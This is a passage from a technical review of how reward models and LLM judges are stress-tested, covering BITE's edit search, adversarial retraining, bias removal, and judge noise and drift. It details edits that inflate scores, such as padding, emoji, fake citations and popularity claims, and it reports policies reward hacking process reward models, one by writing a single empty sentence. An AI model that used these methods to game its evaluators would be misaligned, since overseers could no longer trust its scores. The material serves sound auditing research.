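| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

With consistency training, the drop in accuracy on chat questions shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9. The model was 4.3 points more accurate after the transformations, which is a real benefit, but the other 3.1 points of the reduction came from its lower accuracy before them. On safety questions, the drop also shrank, but the consistency-trained model was less accurate both before and after the transformations, so comparing only the drops would favor the worse model.

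Tamber and colleagues found much less benefit from training on paraphrases. They edited a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one. Simple character and word changes succeeded 93.3% of the time against an ordinary reward model and 92.7% of the time against a paraphrase-trained one. The average number of steps rose from 98 to 128, so the training slowed the search but rarely stopped it. The two teams used different data and models, but the kind of test probably explains more of the gap between their results. A fixed transformation gives the reward model one chance to fail, while this search scored up to 256 candidates at each step and kept the best.

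### Stable under rewording, weak on broken reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Developers use them mainly for mathematics, where a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen. Both have 7 billion parameters and give scores from 0 to 1.

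Both were very stable under changes of style. Rephrasing a solution, making it longer or shorter, or reordering the text within a step lowered the average score by 0.01 to 0.04. The checking procedure may have made the models look slightly more stable than they are, because the team manually reviewed only pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5 and removed the faulty ones. The edits also covered only part of BITE's list and included no invented citations, claims of popularity or emoji.

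Changes that should have lowered the score had mixed effects:

| Change | Average effect, Qwen | Average effect, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An unjustified assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| A different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Skywork's scores barely changed when a solution contained an invented assumption, and Qwen's barely changed when the question was missing. It isn't clear which model is better at detecting a solution to the wrong question, because the averages favour Qwen, but Tiwari and colleagues write in their discussion that Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch and Qwen largely misses it.

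Stability under style edits can't be the only test, because a reward model that gave every answer a score of 0.7 would be perfectly stable and useless. The size of a style gain also means little unless it is compared with the gap between the model's scores for correct and incorrect answers. A gain of 0.5 is minor if that gap is five points, but it can reverse the ranking if the gap is 0.3. An auditor should therefore run a second set of edits that damage the content, such as changing a number or deleting a necessary step, and report those score changes beside the style gains.

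### Searches that produce training data

Several teams have searched for a reward model's mistakes to train on them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which writes new answers one token at a time. To find good answers with wrongly low scores, REFORM uses a language model that usually writes good answers. The model proposes its most likely next tokens at each position, and REFORM picks one that gives the partial answer a low score while keeping the text fluent. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a model trained to prefer bad answers and picks tokens that give the partial answer a high score instead.

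REFORM needs far more queries than BITE. With ten candidates per token, a 200-token answer would take 2,000 scores. REFORM doesn't need a list of edits, but it also doesn't preserve the meaning of any particular answer, because the new text only has to be clearly good or clearly bad. Prompting a language model with a list of likely weaknesses worked reasonably well for finding bad answers with high scores, but it failed to find good answers with low scores.

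Pathmanathan and Huang applied REFORM to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found especially influential. They kept the new answers that reversed the correct ranking, added them to the training data with the right labels, and retrained the reward model. They then tested it with padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. In the version published at ACL in 2026, they report an average robustness improvement of 35% to 45%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs.

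Bukharin and colleagues instead trained a language model to do the search. It received a high reward for answers that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low, since they treated this disagreement as a sign of poor quality. This worked for the extreme answers the search produced, where disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality, but not for ordinary answers, where the correlation was only −0.05.

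The search succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

In a controlled test on 128 questions, the trained attacker succeeded every time, while an older attack that changes only style never did. This doesn't show that BITE's edits would fail, because the definition of success nearly guaranteed the style attack's failure. Under the stricter of two criteria, an answer had to score above average with the target and in roughly the bottom few per cent with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgment. A style edit that preserves meaning shouldn't make an answer that bad. Under the looser criterion, the gold model only had to score the original higher, but it might share the target's biases about style. If both models overvalued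 bold text, adding it would not count as a successful attack.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models could also train against the new reward model for three times as many steps before they began reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answers. This suggests that the reward model had learned more than how to resist this particular attack.

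In the broadest comparison, Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of adversarial training. The success rate of simple character and word changes then fell from 93.3% to 62.7%. Substitutions that a language model suggested as plausible in context still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, although the average number of steps rose from 49 to 83. Even against the reward model without adversarial training, 49 steps could mean more than 12,000 score queries. BITE's edits are much larger than a single word swap, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but withstanding 25 word swaps would be very weak evidence that a reward model is robust.

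### Finding and correcting particular biases

Some newer work tries to identify a reward model's biases and remove them without full retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five strong reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also discovered new biases related to answer order and the styles of particular language models.

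Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last layer of a reward model. That layer multiplies a list of internal features h by a list of weights w and adds up the results. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, they estimate a direction C in which the features move when the attribute changes. They then subtract part of the weights that lie along it:

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

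At λ = 1, moving the features along C no longer changes the score. The method chooses λ for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary pairs falls by no more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it selects the attributes that influence the scores most, without needing human preference labels.

The correction raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Arena-StyleConflict consists of pairs in which style conflicts with human preference. The original models averaged only about 33% on it, and the correction brought them to about 51%, which is roughly what random guessing would score.

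This method starts from a list of attributes, just as BITE starts from a list of edits, whereas *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to discover the attributes. It trains a language model to read two answers and describe, in ordinary words, what made one score higher. It then tests each description by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

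Between 38% and 48% of the trained system's descriptions passed both tests, depending on the target reward model and the explainer. When GPT-4o was prompted to explain the same scores, 35% to 38% of its descriptions passed both. He and colleagues used descriptions of superficial behaviours to build new training pairs, which made the reward model more robust on tests of reward hacking.

An auditor could use the same approach to extend BITE's list of eight edits, adding descriptions that pass both tests on a sample of answers as new arms. The removal test can also check BITE's own results. If adding Markdown raises the score but removing it from the same answer doesn't lower it again, something else in the rewrite probably caused the gain.

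Corrections for length bias need to be tested within individual questions as well as across all of them. Lamparth and colleagues examined an earlier method for removing the correlation between length and score. With all AlpacaEval questions pooled, the method reduced the correlation's average strength across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, four of the corrected models favoured shorter answers, and three of those had a stronger length preference than before the correction. During training, a model's answers are compared with other answers to the same question, so the pooled figure would have been misleading.

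### Training as a search against the scorer

Lamparth and colleagues treat reinforcement learning against a reward model as a contextual bandit, with the question as the context and every possible answer as an arm. Training the model, called the policy, is therefore the same kind of problem as BITE's search, but with many more arms and a much larger budget of score queries. One of their training runs took 600 steps. If each step scored 256 answers, the run would use 153,600 queries, nearly 6,000 times as many as a BITE search. The policy also carries what it learns from one question to the next, which BITE's published algorithm doesn't do.

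A small style gain can have a large effect under this pressure. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The policy π that best balances score and penalty satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y')-r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

With β = 0.1, a gain of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the edited version by about 148. With β = 0.02, which Lamparth et al. and Tamber et al. both used, the factor is about 72 billion. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, and algorithms such as GRPO rescale the scores, so these figures don't predict the results of training. But they show why a gain that looks minor in an audit can come to dominate a policy's style.

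The formula also implies that training may never exploit some weaknesses. If the starting policy almost never writes the edited version, training may not sample it, in which case it can't reinforce it. An auditor can estimate the risk of exploitation by checking how often the policy already uses the style that BITE found.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on competition mathematics, using only scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model. The average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 during training, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. They then rephrased the trained policy's solutions to a new set of problems, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The original policy scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed about 43% of the gain. The remaining gain is hardly evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy was so low during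 training.

This appears to contradict the finding that style does not affect process reward models' scores. The results may differ because the stability test used Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model and the training run used the smaller one. They may also differ because the stability test used ordinary solutions, while training had selected wording that happened to score highly. Running the rephrasing test on policies trained against the larger model would help distinguish these explanations.

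The Qwen model failed in a different way. Tiwari and colleagues first used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise its scores for flawed solutions, but found none. When they trained a policy against the same model, the policy's score reached the maximum within 100 steps and its accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, then stop. That sentence contains no mathematical error for the Qwen model to penalise. The gradient search couldn't have found this answer because it could only add tokens to an existing solution, and a search limited to meaning-preserving edits couldn't have found it either.

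Fixing a weakness found by an audit can also expose another. Lamparth and colleagues penalised long answers during training, and average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither change occurred without the length penalty. They also proved that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends partly on the policy that will train against the reward model, which may write answers unlike any in the set.

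A 25-round search can therefore prove that a reward model has a particular weakness, but a failed search is only weak evidence that training won't expose one. For stronger evidence, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the reward model with at least two starting policies. The tester can either train each policy briefly or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The tester then measures whether the resulting answers are more accurate, and whether they have become longer, more confident or more sycophantic. Choosing the highest-scoring answer requires no training, so an auditor could do it alongside BITE on the same questions.

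## How scores respond to single and combined edits

A linear model describes a judge only roughly. An edit's gain depends on the answer's current score, the edits already in it and the judge, and LinUCB is given none of this directly. Research on judges uses linear models in several places, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

### Three claims about linearity

- LinUCB assumes that an edit's gain is linear in the embedding of the question and answer, so it must be a weighted sum of the 384 numbers in the context.
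- Yang and colleagues also fitted a regression after their searches. It assumes that the change in score is linear in countable features of style, such as the number of words or italic phrases.
- Research on the inside of judges has found that a bias moves the model's internal numbers along a few fixed directions.

None of these implies the others. If scores were exactly linear in style features, ten extra words would add the same amount to any answer's score, the gains from different edits would add up, and the order of the edits wouldn't matter. If each edit also changed the features by a fixed amount, its gain would be fixed, and a bandit wouldn't need context. LinUCB's assumption is looser because it lets the gain vary with the text.

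Yang and colleagues write that the true relationship is "likely highly non-linear", but that they chose a linear model because it is simple, fast and often works well. Nobody appears to have tested how well it predicts the gains in a judge's scores. An auditor could apply one edit to about a thousand different questions, fit a linear model that predicts the gain from the embedding on most of them, and check whether it predicts the gains on the rest better than the average gain does.

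### BITE's sensitivity profiles

For each judge, Yang and colleagues fitted

$$\Delta s=\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j\,\Delta f_j+\epsilon$$

Here Δs is the difference between a version's score and the original answer's score, Δf_j is the difference in style feature j, and ε is the error. The coefficient β_j estimates how much one more unit of feature j adds to the score when the other features stay the same. The 18 features covered readability, structure and word choice.

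Length and italics had strong positive coefficients for all five judges. The coefficients of other features differed in sign between judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B gave higher scores to answers with more special characters, with coefficients of about 0.25, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave them lower scores. Yang and colleagues call each judge's set of coefficients its "vulnerability fingerprint".

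These coefficients show which features accompanied high scores during the searches, not what each feature does by itself. One edit can change several features at once. For example, adding a claim that most people approve of an answer also makes the answer longer. None of the features the paper describes captures such a claim, so the regression may attribute the claim's effect to length.

The search favours high-scoring versions as starting points for later edits. Most edits add text, so later versions tend to be both longer and higher-scoring, even if something other than length raised their scores. Many versions also share a question and a starting score, so their scores are not independent. A regression that treats them as independent will make too many coefficients appear significant.

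The features may also miss much of what raises scores. When Yang and colleagues subtracted the effect of style using regressions on style features, the average lift hardly changed, even when the regression was non-linear. An auditor could get cleaner estimates by applying randomly chosen edits to original answers and comparing the results, since the search would then not influence which answers received which edits.

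### Directions inside a judge

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied how these numbers change when an answer contains a cue that shouldn't affect its score. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added favourable and unfavourable cues of seven types. One favourable cue claimed that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, and its unfavourable counterpart claimed that 87% had found it unhelpful.

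Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10, and Xu and colleagues examined the hidden states of three of them, with between 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three to five directions captured most of the shift for each type of bias. The team then changed the hidden state h directly:

$$h'=h+c\,v$$

where v is a bias direction and c sets the size and sign of the change. Adding v while the judge read an unedited answer reproduced the biased score. Subtracting it while the judge read an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random directions of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect. Directions for other types of bias had less than half the effect of the right one but much more than random directions, so the types are distinct but partly related.

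This is good evidence that the directions influence scores, but it covers only part of what BITE does. Xu and colleagues estimated the directions from cases in which a cue had moved the score by at least two points, and they tested steering with three unfavourable cues. Steering "in both directions" therefore meant lowering a normal score and restoring a lowered one, whereas BITE is meant to raise a score above its normal level.

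### Equal shifts inside, unequal gains outside

The score wouldn't be linear in the edit even if the edit moved the hidden state along a straight line. The size of the shift depends on how the model processes the whole text, so adding two emoji may not move the hidden state twice as far as adding one. The remaining layers then transform the hidden state non-linearly, and the last step turns it into probabilities for the possible scores.

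The last step is enough to break linearity. Suppose a judge is choosing between 8 and 9, and the probability of a 9 is the logistic function of z, a number computed from the hidden state. Three edits each raise z by 2:

| z | Probability of a 9 | Rise in the average score | Most likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | – | 8 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 9 |

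Each edit changes z by the same amount, but their effects on the average score differ by a factor of two. If the judge always returns its most likely score, the three edits raise the score by 0, 1 and 0. A tester would conclude that only the second edit worked, although it raised the score only because the first had already shifted z.

In the scores that Xu and colleagues collected, unfavourable cues also had a much larger effect than favourable ones. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 to 0.94 points, depending on the judge. Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24, even with two types that backfired left out of the average. One of those two, the claim of popularity, lowered the Llama judge's scores by about 0.46 points on average, while the claim of unpopularity lowered them by 1.56. A linear model that treated the two claims as opposites would wrongly predict that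 one of them raises scores.

The asymmetry remained after stricter instructions lowered the average starting score from about 8.5 to about 5.5, so a lack of room at the top of the scale doesn't explain it.

BITE raises pointwise scores by about two points, much more than these single-cue effects. The experiments used different judges, prompts and edits, but BITE also combines edits and keeps the highest of 26 scores. The average effect of one cue is therefore a poor guide to how far a search can raise a score.

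Xu and colleagues also found that the same cue can raise scores by different amounts on different topics. A statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised the Llama judge's score by 0.41 points on school mathematics problems and by 1.15 on graduate-level science questions. BITE can't use such differences because it starts over with each question.

### The limits of the scale

Suppose an edit adds two points to a score, up to the scale's maximum. On BITE's 9-point scale, it would add 2 points to a score of 5, 1 point to a score of 8 and none to a score of 9.

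LinUCB can't represent this pattern if the answers have nearly the same embedding, as versions of one answer usually do. Suppose it tries the edit once on an answer scored 5 and once on an answer scored 9, with identical contexts of length 1. It then predicts a gain of 2/3 for both answers, which is 1.33 points too low for one and 0.67 too high for the other. Without the ridge penalty, it would predict a gain of 1, which is off by 1 point for each answer. This error is ten times the misspecification of 0.1 that added 249 points to the regret bound.

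Adding the current score to the context would help, but the gain isn't linear in the score either, since it stays at 2 for every score up to 7 and then falls. In this example, three yes-or-no features would fit the gain exactly: no room for the score to rise, one point of room, and two or more points of room.

BITE's own results look as though its search ran into a ceiling on scores. On AlpacaEval, the standard deviation of pointwise scores fell from 2.72 before the search to 1.31 after it. Equal gains would have left the spread unchanged, so answers that started low must have gained more than those that started high, though some of the low first scores may have been due to chance.

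How soon a search reaches the top of the scoring scale depends on the judge and the task. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that Qwen3-235B gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems a score near 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale. For chatbot answers, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges often scored the preferred answer in a pair above 8 out of 10 and the rejected one only slightly lower.

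The choice of scale also affects how much an edit can raise a score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 numerical scales, then converted the scores to a 0–100 range. The average Arena-Hard score was 97.4 with a 0–5 scale, 93.3 with a 0–10 scale and 88.3 with a 0.3–0.7 scale. On the 0–5 scale, a perfect attack could add an average of only 0.13 points out of 5, so a small increase wouldn't show that the judge ignores style. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the differences between scales. The team compared a 0.74–1.48 scale with the 0–5 scale in two tests, and the scores clearly differed on 28.8% of Arena-Hard answers in one test and 13.8% in the other.

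Some judges rarely use the top of the scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges with human markers on essays from Brazil's ENEM exam, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Chance explains part of this, because the top fifth by human mark includes essays that the markers happened to overrate. Still, an auditor should find the highest score a judge gives in practice and treat it as the ceiling when measuring how far a score can rise.

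Coarse scores cause a similar problem in the middle of the scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 could score Thai bar-exam essays in half-point steps, but all 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5. With such a judge, most edits would gain nothing and a few would gain four points. A bandit would learn little from the edits that gained nothing, even if some had brought the answer close to the higher score.

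### Combined edits

Two edits interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If s₀ is the original score, s_a and s_b are the scores after each edit alone, and s_ab is the score after both, the interaction is

$$I=s_{ab}-s_a-s_b+s_0$$

The score ceiling can make unrelated edits appear to interact. Suppose bold text and an emoji each add two points, and the maximum score is 9. An answer that starts at 4 rises to 8 with both edits, so the interaction is I = 8 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 0. An answer that starts at 6 can only reach 9, so I = 9 − 8 − 8 + 6 = −1. Auditors studying how edits combine should therefore use answers that start well below the maximum score.

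Other interactions come from the text itself. The first header may make a long answer easier to follow, while a fourth adds little. The order of edits can matter because BITE's helper model rewrites the whole answer with each edit. For example, converting an answer to JSON may delete an emoji added in an earlier round, but an emoji added after the conversion would remain.

The closest study is *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which added persuasive sentences to incorrect mathematics solutions that judges scored from 0 to 5. One kind of sentence appealed to consistency with the judge's past assessments, and another to the judge's identity as a model that values logic. All 14 judges gave higher scores in at least some cases.

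On 40 problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, the consistency appeal raised the average score from Qwen 2.5 14B by 1.7% (about 0.06 points) and the identity appeal raised it by 1.5% (about 0.05 points). Together they raised it by 7.2% (about 0.25 points), more than twice the sum of their separate effects.

This shows that effects can be more than additive, at least on one small set of problems. Hwang and colleagues reported only the ten strongest pairs, so the result doesn't show that effects are usually more than additive. That selection favours pairs that worked unusually well together, whether by interaction or by luck.

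No published study appears to have tested BITE's eight edits in every ordered pair on the same answers. Such a test would be practical for an auditor with free access to the judge. It needs 73 versions of each answer: the original, eight with one edit, and 64 with two edits in a set order, including repeats of the same edit. Scoring each version ten times would take 730 queries per answer.

The repeats matter because the interaction combines the errors of four scores. If a single score has a standard deviation of 0.5, an interaction estimated from ten scores per version has a standard error of about 0.32. A test on one answer could detect only large interactions, but averaging over 25 answers would reduce the error from scoring noise to about 0.06.

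### An edit can help with one judge and hurt with another

Length had a positive coefficient for all five of BITE's judges, but other judges respond differently. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

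| Judge | Length bias |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

The results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash agree with BITE's regression, which covered both models. Claude's preference for shorter answers amounts to only six verdicts out of 50, so it could be due to chance, but it clearly differs from Llama's preference for longer ones. The five judges treated padding differently, but all of them chose the longer answer at least 88% of the time when it was more complete.

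In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested newer judges on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They added padding or an invented citation to either the better or the worse answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each edit changed the share of verdicts favoring the edited answer.

| Judge | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
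|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 | −19 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 | −22 | −38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 | −22 | −36 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured both edits, while all five of the 2026 judges disfavoured them. A test that padded only the worse answer would have missed this, because the newer judges already rejected that answer in about 94% to 98% of these pairs, leaving little room for padding to make it lose more often. The ceiling at 9 causes the same problem at the top of the scale. The test had plenty of room to detect a reward for padding, so it does establish that padding no longer helps a worse answer much.

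The judging prompt instructed every judge to ignore length, so the newer judges' reaction to padding is a failure to follow that instruction, unless they lowered scores because the padding made answers less clear. A prompt without the instruction might produce a different result. The reaction to citations is harder to call a bias because the citations were false and some were implausible. Lukassen and colleagues note that marking an answer down for them may be sound judgment.

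Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone had an even larger effect, hurting it by 55 to 77 percentage points with the 2026 judges. These figures combine cheerful, sad, angry and fearful versions, so they don't show how BITE's cheerful edit would do. Claims that most people preferred the worse answer still helped that answer by 1 to 9 points.

These tests were all pairwise, and the same edits may work differently when a judge scores one answer at a time. If the newer judges also give lower scores for padding and citations in that setting, random choice would waste many of its 25 rounds on those edits. LinUCB could learn to avoid them, so its lead over random choice might be larger than it was with the older judges. Running BITE and its random-edit baseline on a 2026 judge would test this.

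## How stable a judge is across repeated calls and versions

A score increase after an edit measures the edit's effect only if the judge would give the unedited text about the same score every time. Judges are often less consistent than this, even at settings that should remove all randomness. Yang and colleagues don't report how much their judges' scores vary across repeated calls on the same text, so some of BITE's score gains may be due to chance.

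### Noise and drift

Suppose that in round t a judge gives the text y a score of

$$S_t(y)=\mu_t(y)+\eta_t$$

Here μ_t(y) is the average score y would get over many calls in round t, and η_t is noise that averages zero. UCB can handle this noise because trying an edit more times brings its average gain closer to the true one. Drift, a change in μ_t during the search, makes UCB unreliable because an edit's average gain then mixes results from before and after the change, and the bonus keeps shrinking as if all those results still applied.

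Scores can change for four reasons:

- Call-to-call variation: the judge reads the same text again, words its feedback differently and arrives at a different score.
- Server load: the number of requests a server handles at once can affect the result.
- Silent updates: the provider changes the model, its instructions or the server software but keeps the model's name.
- Announced version changes: the provider releases a new version, and the tester moves to it by choice or because the old one closes.

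Call-to-call variation and load mostly add noise. Updates and new versions usually move the average.

BITE is more exposed to drift than an ordinary bandit because it calculates each edit's gain by subtracting a stored score. If the judge becomes two points harsher halfway through a search, the answers in the pool keep their old scores, so every new version looks two points worse than it is. Most new versions then drop out of the pool, and BITE can keep editing the old answers and recording false losses until its budget runs out. If the judge becomes two points more lenient, the first edits after the change look two points better than they are. New versions soon replace the old ones in the pool and the gains return to normal, but the final lift still includes the extra two points.

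Scoring the earlier version again in the same round as the new one would prevent both errors, but it would take twice as many queries.

### Repeated calls

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, but the same input often still produces different outputs on shared servers. The server processes several requests together, and the grouping can change how the arithmetic rounds. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges.

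Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured the effect on four judges, all run at temperature zero on one Google cloud service. Each judge compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, and each comparison was run ten times. There were 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval. The table shows how often two runs of the same comparison gave different verdicts.

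| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Most verdicts never changed across repeated runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those comparisons two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. For the other judges, the rate was 34% to 40% on the comparisons where their verdicts changed, so the judges differ mainly in how many comparisons are affected. These figures may be too low, because the service could have returned some stored answers instead of running the judge again.

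Much of this noise averages out over a benchmark. The five models Gemini ranked highest were the same in all ten runs, but Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of runs.

Random variation between calls doesn't average out in a search on one question. Suppose an unedited answer would win a close comparison in 20% of calls, whichever answer comes first. BITE runs both orders, so the unedited answer has a 4% chance of winning both in any round and a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 25 rounds. If BITE's judges were about as stable as Gemini 2.5 Pro, only a minority of comparisons would be close enough for this to happen, and luck couldn't explain most of BITE's pairwise successes. But Yang and colleagues don't report the judges' temperature, and a higher temperature would make more comparisons unstable.

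In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times at OpenAI's default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. This is a different measure from Ayyagari's. If 13.6% of verdicts on a pair are in the minority, two randomly chosen runs disagree about 23.5% of the time.

Several features of the test would raise that figure. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and randomised the order of the answers, so some of the flips may come from position bias rather than random variation. At temperature zero, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 1, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. A majority vote of 11 raised this to 95%, but for the least stable questions even 50 votes did not reach that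 level.

For BITE's pointwise searches, the spread of scores matters more. Yagubyan also scored each answer separately 50 times on a 10-point scale and found a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. In Ayyagari's pointwise test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's standard deviation averaged only 0.11 on opening questions and 0.21 on follow-up questions that it saw without the earlier conversation. Both averages may understate the noise in the middle of the scale, because most of the answers scored above 9 out of 10.

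The most stable judge in one test can be among the less stable in another. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models score a company chatbot's answers from 0 to 1, ten times each. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 almost eliminated the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores but made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, the most stable of Ayyagari's judges. The two tests differed in task, verdict format and server, so an auditor should measure noise with the prompt and service that the audit will use.

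Lau also found that the noise isn't always bell-shaped. At temperature 1, Gemini's accuracy score for a few answers jumped between 0 and 1. A search that keeps the highest score would almost certainly record a 1 for these answers. Software that reads the scores can also add errors. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, the software failed to find a verdict in about 24% of Gemini's responses, and enforcing a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem.

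A judge can also be very consistent and still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet the share of their verdicts for the answer in a given position differed from an even split by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points, respectively. Repeating the calls would only reproduce such a bias, or a preference for emoji, more precisely. A consistent judge is also easier to exploit, because noise doesn't hide which edits work.

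### The effect of server load

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, planned to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They preregistered stability thresholds, and the model missed them in two campaigns. In the first, repeated rankings of the same solutions had a correlation of 0.40, against a required 0.90. In the second, the responses to identical requests sent a day apart had an agreement of 0.78, against a required 0.99.

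Follow-up tests suggest that repeated calls disagree because of noise rather than overnight drift. Agreement was 0.805 for repeats on the same day and 0.800 for repeats on different days. Median agreement was between 0.74 and 0.88 for four providers, and the metadata returned with the responses didn't predict stability.

Zhu and Zhang then ran a model on their own server, using software designed to give the same result however many requests it processes together. This reduced disagreement while the server was quiet, but under concurrent load disagreement rose 8.4-fold, back to about the level of the shared services.

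These figures come from an unusually hard case, in which the differences between candidates were millions of times smaller than the noise, so they don't predict how much a score on a 9-point scale would vary. But they show that running a judge on your own server isn't enough to make it repeatable. They also suggest that an auditor who scores the originals one at a time and the edited versions in large parallel batches can't separate the effect of the edits from the effect of load. Mixing originals and edited versions in every batch solves this.

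### Why the highest of 25 scores is too high

Suppose a tester submits the same unedited text 25 times and keeps the highest score. If the noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest score is on average 1.97σ above the text's true average. With σ = 0.5, noise alone produces an apparent gain of about one point. Yagubyan's figure of 0.60 would give 1.18 points, and Ayyagari's 0.11 would give about 0.2.

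Judge noise distorts the success rate even more. Suppose a judge gives whole-number scores and rates a text 7 three-quarters of the time, 6 an eighth of the time and 8 an eighth of the time. The standard deviation is again 0.5. If the judge scores the text once and then scores the identical text 25 more times, the best of those 25 scores is at least one point above the first 85% of the time. For comparison, BITE's pointwise success rates on Arena-Hard were 94% to 96%. With only one further score, the 85% would fall to 20%, so a comparison between BITE and a single rewrite also partly measures how many chances each method had.

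BITE's versions do differ from one another, and this makes the error smaller. Let σ_v be the standard deviation of their true average scores. If these are also normal and independent, luck contributes about

$$1.97\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_v^2}}$$

to the highest score. With σ = 0.5 and σ_v = 1, this is 0.44 points instead of 0.98, because the winner is now more likely to be a version that really does score higher. The maximum score of 9 reduces the error further. BITE's average pointwise lift was more than two points, so noise of this size would account for only part of it.

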